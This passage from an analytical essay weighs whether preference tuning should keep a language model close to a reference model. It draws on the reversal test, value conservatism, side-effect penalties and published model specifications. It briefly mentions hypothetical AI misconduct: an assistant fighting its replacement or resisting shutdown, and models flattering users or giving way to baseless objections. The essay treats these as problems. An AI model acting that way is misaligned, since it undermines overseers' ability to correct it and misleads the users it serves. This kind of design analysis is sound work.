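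Another argument starts from how little the feedback covers. On everything else, the reference's behaviour is probably better than whatever training would produce by accident, provided that the reference is already fairly good and that the penalty acts on the subjects in question. Some simple geometry supports this. Suppose quality depends on $n$ traits, rises with slope $g$ in the best direction, and has the same downward curvature $c$ in every direction. A deliberate step of length $s$ in the best direction changes quality by $gs - cs^2/2$. A random direction typically captures only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the slope, so even a lucky random step gains about

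$$\frac{gs}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{cs^2}{2}$$

With 10,000 traits, the lucky step starts to do harm at a hundredth of the length that the deliberate step does. This is a good argument against accidental drift, even if the reference is far from ideal, but not against a deliberate improvement to a particular trait.

Some errors also can't be undone. A developer can withdraw a bad model within hours but can't take back a leaked password. Suppose a proposed change has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 a month for a year and a 10% chance of doing harm of 10 a month. If the developer would notice the harm and reverse the change after one month, the expected total is 9.8. If the harm would continue all year, the expected total is −1.2, which is worse than making no change. If a month of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, testing first and making the change only if it is beneficial gives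 an expected total of 9.9. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to test before changing anything, and a much weaker reason never to change. It is no reason to stay close to the reference if the reference is itself doing irreversible harm.

Finally, users and overseers rely on predictable behaviour. A company may have written software that expects a bare "yes" or "no", and a safety team may have tuned its monitors to the way the old model writes. Brennan and Hamlin's *Practical conservatism* explores a political version of this argument, examining how far conventions and other facts about society could justify favouring the status quo without assuming that what already exists has special value.

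This argument holds only if people have adapted to the reference and KL divergence tracks what they adapted to. The first condition rules out any model that nobody outside the company has used. The second can fail in either direction. If a model answers certain questions with a bare "yes" or "no" 95% of the time and tuning cuts that to 5%, the KL divergence may be only 2.65 nats, but the change breaks the company's software. Another policy could reword every answer and diverge by 50 nats without anyone noticing.

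### Arguments against

How often people write something doesn't show that they approve of it, as the earlier example of a popular misconception showed. Even text that people approve of can be a bad example for an AI to follow, because they wrote it about human beings. Sympathetic stories about people who fight to keep their jobs are common, and those people are usually doing nothing wrong, but an assistant that fights being replaced is a safety problem.

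A reference model can be compared to a tradition, though the comparison works better for a model with years of public use than for a base model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators see conservatism as a standpoint that distrusts abstract reasoning in politics and appeals to living tradition, while leaving room for limited reform. In this comparison, the reference is the tradition and the reward model is the abstract theory. People who live under a tradition feel its effects and can correct it, but nobody has had that experience with a base model's probabilities for what an AI would do.

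The reference may also have the very faults that tuning should remove. Suppose the reference gives way to a user's baseless objection 60% of the time, and the developer wants to reduce that to 1%. At β = 0.1, this requires a reward gap of 0.5 between standing firm and giving way, which corresponds to 62% of raters preferring the firm answer. At β = 1, the gap must be 5, which corresponds to 99.3% of raters preferring the firm answer. That is unlikely when many people enjoy being agreed with.

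A defender of the principle can reply that a known fault is sufficient reason to depart from the reference. That is a fair reply, but someone then has to decide which behaviours are faults. For those behaviours, that decision determines how the model should change, and keeping the model close to the reference only makes the change harder to achieve.

Developers also choose the reference, and most of the people affected by that choice never hear about it. Open recipes such as Tulu 3 describe how they handle the reference, but commercial developers seldom publish that much detail. If the reference determines a model's default stance on rent control, users can't contest the choice or even find out who made it.

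A fixed reference can also become outdated. If medical advice on some condition reverses a year after the developer freezes the reference, the old advice remains the default wherever the raters aren't specialists. Updating the reference would fix this, but repeated updates allow unlimited drift. Giving the original model some permanent weight would limit the drift but would keep its outdated advice partly in force. The principle of staying close to a reference doesn't specify how much weight to give the original model, or when a norm has become outdated.

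### The reversal test

A preference for the reference could also be status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines this as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of its examples is a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service. Customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the other group's service. Similarly, two developers who fine-tune the same base model on different conversations could each come to see their own model's manner as the natural one.

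Bostrom and Ord's test applies when someone thinks that changing a parameter would make things worse overall. If they think the same about changing it in the opposite direction, they should explain why the present value is better than those nearby, since only a few values of a continuous parameter can be local optima. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human intelligence. People who oppose raising it by safe means rarely want to lower it, so they are committed to the view that the current level is about right.

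To apply the test to a reference, we need a parameter. One choice is a position $\lambda$ on the path from the base model through the SFT model:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

This is the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the SFT model at $\lambda = 1$, and larger values continue in the same direction. Suppose again that the base model expresses a minority view in 20% of its answers and the SFT model in 1%. The figure is 4.8% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.2% at $\lambda = 1.5$. Someone who defends the SFT model and thinks both of these would be worse has to give a reason for preferring 1% other than that fine-tuning produced it.

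Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to meet the challenge, including arguing that some process has already optimised the parameter, as evolution presumably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. A developer who compared many checkpoints and kept the best can make a similar argument. But their doubts about evolution apply almost unchanged to training. The environment may have changed since, for example from chat to running software. The old trade-offs may no longer apply, the search may have missed better options, and the process may have optimised something other than what people care about. A checkpoint chosen for its low validation loss is near an optimum for imitating examples, but we can infer little from that about its political stance.

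Transition costs are another possible answer. Even if the metric system is better, the United States could be right to keep its own units because of the cost of switching. This is a serious argument for a released model with many users, though Bostrom and Ord point out that such costs come once, while the benefits of a better value last. Changing an SFT model that nobody has used would disrupt hardly anyone.

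Defenders of staying close to the reference can reply that the possible losses from a change may be much larger than the possible gains. This can be right, but uncertainty alone doesn't establish it, because results can also turn out better than expected. Defenders have to argue that the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. That seems easy for a change that might make a model resist shutdown and hard for a change in how often it mentions a minority view.

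Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, adds a reason based on the effort of deliberation. He cycles the same way to each place he visits because working out the best route every time isn't worth the effort. Developers are in a similar position, since nobody can review every habit of a language model. This may be the best general answer a defender has, but it justifies keeping the reference's behaviour only until someone has looked into it. By contrast, critics of status quo bias usually give no weight to how long something has existed or how much went into building it, so three months of work on an SFT model wouldn't count as a reason to stay close to it.

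Bostrom and Ord also offer a stricter version, the double reversal test, which accounts for transition costs and risk. In tuning, it could apply to a developer who learns that a new batch of web text would make a model more sycophantic and adds fine-tuning that exactly cancels the effect. If the developer later filters out the bad text but keeps the extra fine-tuning, the model will be less sycophantic than it ever was. The developer surely shouldn't add sycophantic examples to restore the old level, which suggests that the extra fine-tuning would have been a good idea from the start. If the change were instead to the model's mix of British and American spelling, restoring the old balance might be sensible, because readers are used to it and neither spelling is better. Bostrom and Ord reach a similar conclusion about making everyone four inches taller, which would mean redesigning clothes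 and buildings for no obvious benefit.

The test therefore gives different results for different traits, and it applies only to traits that vary by degree. It is also less decisive for large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The test does show that an appeal to the reference alone justifies very little about any trait that someone has singled out for attention, though it can't show that closeness to a reference is wrong in general.

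### Whether a reference has value because it exists

All the replies so far concern drawbacks, risks and effort. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a different kind of conservatism, a bias toward keeping what has value even when something of greater value could replace it. On this view, people should value some things as the particular things they are, not only for the amount of value they contain. People may also value a thing for its special relation to them, and they should accept some things as given.

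*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed it and used the same rare material to make an even better statue of Eve. Many people would object, even though they agree that *Eve* would be better. Nebel uses the Book of Job, in which Job loses his children and later has ten more, who don't make up for the loss.

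If G. A. Cohen is right, someone can sometimes pass the reversal test without claiming that the present point is optimal, because a change in either direction would damage an existing thing of value. Nebel argues that this is a reason to prefer the status quo. He calls this defense of the status quo only partial, since the benefits of a change can still outweigh that reason. Pugh and colleagues note that for Cohen, justice always outweighs it.

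Critics doubt that the examples support so much. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that historical significance can explain many of them, so that *David* would have more value than its replacement. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) concludes that the usual cases don't favour G. A. Cohen's view over standard ones, although a newly constructed case may. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to preserve things because people are attached to them and breaking that attachment is painful. This reason applies even to things of fairly neutral value.

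Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains G. A. Cohen's essay, finds a structural problem in the view. His argument can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose an existing thing is worth 10 and existing things get a bonus of 3. Replacing it with something worth 12 isn't justified, but replacing it with something worth 14 is. If someone mistakenly switches to the thing worth 12, it gets the bonus too and counts as 15, so switching to the one worth 14 is no longer justified. The same thing can happen when a developer keeps resetting the reference and always favours the latest one, because the outcome then depends on the order in which improvements arrived.

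Bader also asks what the view implies for existing things that are bad. If they get no protection, someone must first sort the good from the bad. A base model would need the same sorting, because it contains both knowledge and prejudice.

The case for giving a reference model G. A. Cohen's kind of protection is even weaker than these objections suggest. Making *Eve* required destroying *David*, but preference tuning changes a copy of the reference, and the original weights remain on disk however far the policy moves. Anyone who thinks a particular model has value in itself has a reason to store it, and perhaps to keep it available, but no reason to make its successor resemble it.

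A model that people use and like can disappear. Nebel's opening example is New Coke, which did better than the old formula in blind taste tests but failed because customers objected to losing the original. People can become attached to a chatbot's manner in the same way, and on Quigley's account that gives some reason to preserve it. A checkpoint that finished training last month has no such following. Pugh and colleagues make a similar point with a newly carved *Eve*, which has no history and so seems much easier than *David* to replace with something better.

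The case for closeness therefore depends almost entirely on the risk of change and on people's reliance on what they know. Testing can reduce the risk, and notice and time to adapt can reduce the reliance. Pugh and colleagues also discuss G. A. Cohen's wish for All Souls College in Oxford to keep its character without staying exactly the same. The college has added plumbing and electricity without losing that character. KL divergence doesn't capture this distinction, because it depends only on the probabilities of texts and not on which features matter to people.

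### Similar behaviour and small effects

Most existing things worth protecting are outside the model, and a model can start damaging them without any change in its behavior. Suppose the reference is an SFT model that suggests commands for tidying up a computer, and one command in 1,000 would delete something the user needs. When users read each command before running it, they catch 95% of the bad ones, so out of 20,000 commands, 20 are bad and one does damage. If a system runs the same model's commands automatically, all 20 do damage, even though the KL divergence from the reference is exactly zero.

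Another line of research tries to limit an agent's effects directly. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised simulated agents for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been from a baseline. The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes that have nothing to do with it. In one example, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person can't eat it |
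| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own good work. After earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, it puts the vase back and lets it break |
| The world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step | Earlier damage becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to repair it |

The first and last rows resemble the dilemma over references. Legitimate change counts as damage when the baseline is fixed at the start, while a baseline that keeps moving leaves out changes that have already happened. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline because it avoided both the sushi and the vase problems in their simulations.

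But a reference penalty compares what a model writes, while penalties on an agent's effects compare what happens afterwards. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation, only a comparison of outcomes would have revealed the harm. A developer who wants to prevent irreversible harm from an agent that acts in the world has more reason to limit the agent's effects, or to require confirmation before certain actions, than to keep its text close to an old model's.

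Measuring effects is harder, though. The simulated worlds were small grids in which a program could work out what would have happened otherwise, but nobody can do that for a conversation about someone's marriage. "Doing nothing" also isn't well defined for a chatbot, since refusing to answer a person in an emergency has effects too.

### Writing the defaults down

A developer that knows which defaults it wants can state them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it does this because people need a clear public framework for AI behaviour that they can understand and help shape. A frozen checkpoint does not provide such a framework.

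OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the company's guidance around five values so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The revision adds a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic takes a more conservative approach in *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026). It wants Claude to keep a very strong default toward conventional, expected behaviour, even when Claude's own reasoning leads to an unconventional conclusion, as a check on arguments that seem convincing but are wrong.

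That is conservatism based on risk, much like the best arguments for closeness to a reference, but it favors staying close to human conventions instead of a model. The difference matters when a model's behavior departs from those conventions. If the SFT model used as the reference flatters people, a reference penalty helps preserve the flattery, whereas a written default of honest professional conduct counts against it. Conventions can also change, at least in principle, without anyone retraining a checkpoint. But people disagree about conventions, and none yet exists for much of what AI agents do.

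A written default is also limited by the training that puts it into practice. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution and promises to be open about the gaps. The legal scholar Yuval Shany complains, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the document explains little about how Anthropic uses it in training and does not make clear what sources the company's more specific guidelines draw on. Publishing principles therefore doesn't fully answer the objection about undisclosed choices.

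Vague wording is another weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the Model Spec solid overall but thinks many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. No document can cover everything, either. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance. Broad written values leave more of a model's style to the reference, or to other parts of training, than detailed rules do.

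A developer could combine closeness to a reference with a written specification by putting the relevant part of the specification in the reference model's prompt and penalising the trained model for departing from the answers the reference then writes. The trained model's defaults would come partly from a text that people can read, but they would still depend on how the reference model interprets it.

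### Choosing by domain and auditing the reference

The arguments for closeness are stronger for some kinds of behaviour than for others, so applying a single reference model and penalty weight to all of them is crude. A developer could instead choose a different reference model or β for each domain, because the exact mathematical solution holds for each prompt separately.

| Behaviour | Best reason for staying close | Sensible anchor |
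|---|---|---|
| Output formats that other software reads | Users depend on them | The last released model |
| Grammar and general knowledge | Accidental changes mostly do harm | The SFT model |
| Replies to people in crisis | Errors may be irreversible, and an older model may have a long record | A released model whose replies specialists have reviewed |
| Contested political questions | Hardly any | A written policy, checked by measurement |
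| Actions with real-world effects | Little, since familiar actions can have new effects | Limits on the effects, or human approval |

Prompts aren't labelled to show which anchor applies. A student's economics homework may turn into a question about rent control, and a model that switched anchors halfway through could become inconsistent. Writing separate justifications would also take more work than choosing a single checkpoint, and a reference was attractive because it reduced the need for such deliberation. But a developer can write justifications for a few dozen important behaviours without building a different penalty for each.

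An audit would check whether those justifications match what the reference preserves. For each trait, the developer would sample answers to the same questions from the reference and the tuned policy, then classify them. This is practical for common traits, since detecting a rise from 10% to 12% with 80% power at the usual significance level takes about 3,800 answers from each model. Rare behaviours need far more answers, or prompts designed to bring them out. The developer should also audit the reference itself before training, because comparing the two models won't reveal a fault they share.

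Unlike a penalty, an audit lets people decide about each trait, and they can apply the reversal test to whatever it finds. But it covers only traits that somebody thought to list, and closeness helps least with those. Automatic comparisons can extend the list a little. For example, counting which words each new checkpoint uses much more often than the previous one would probably have caught the goblins.
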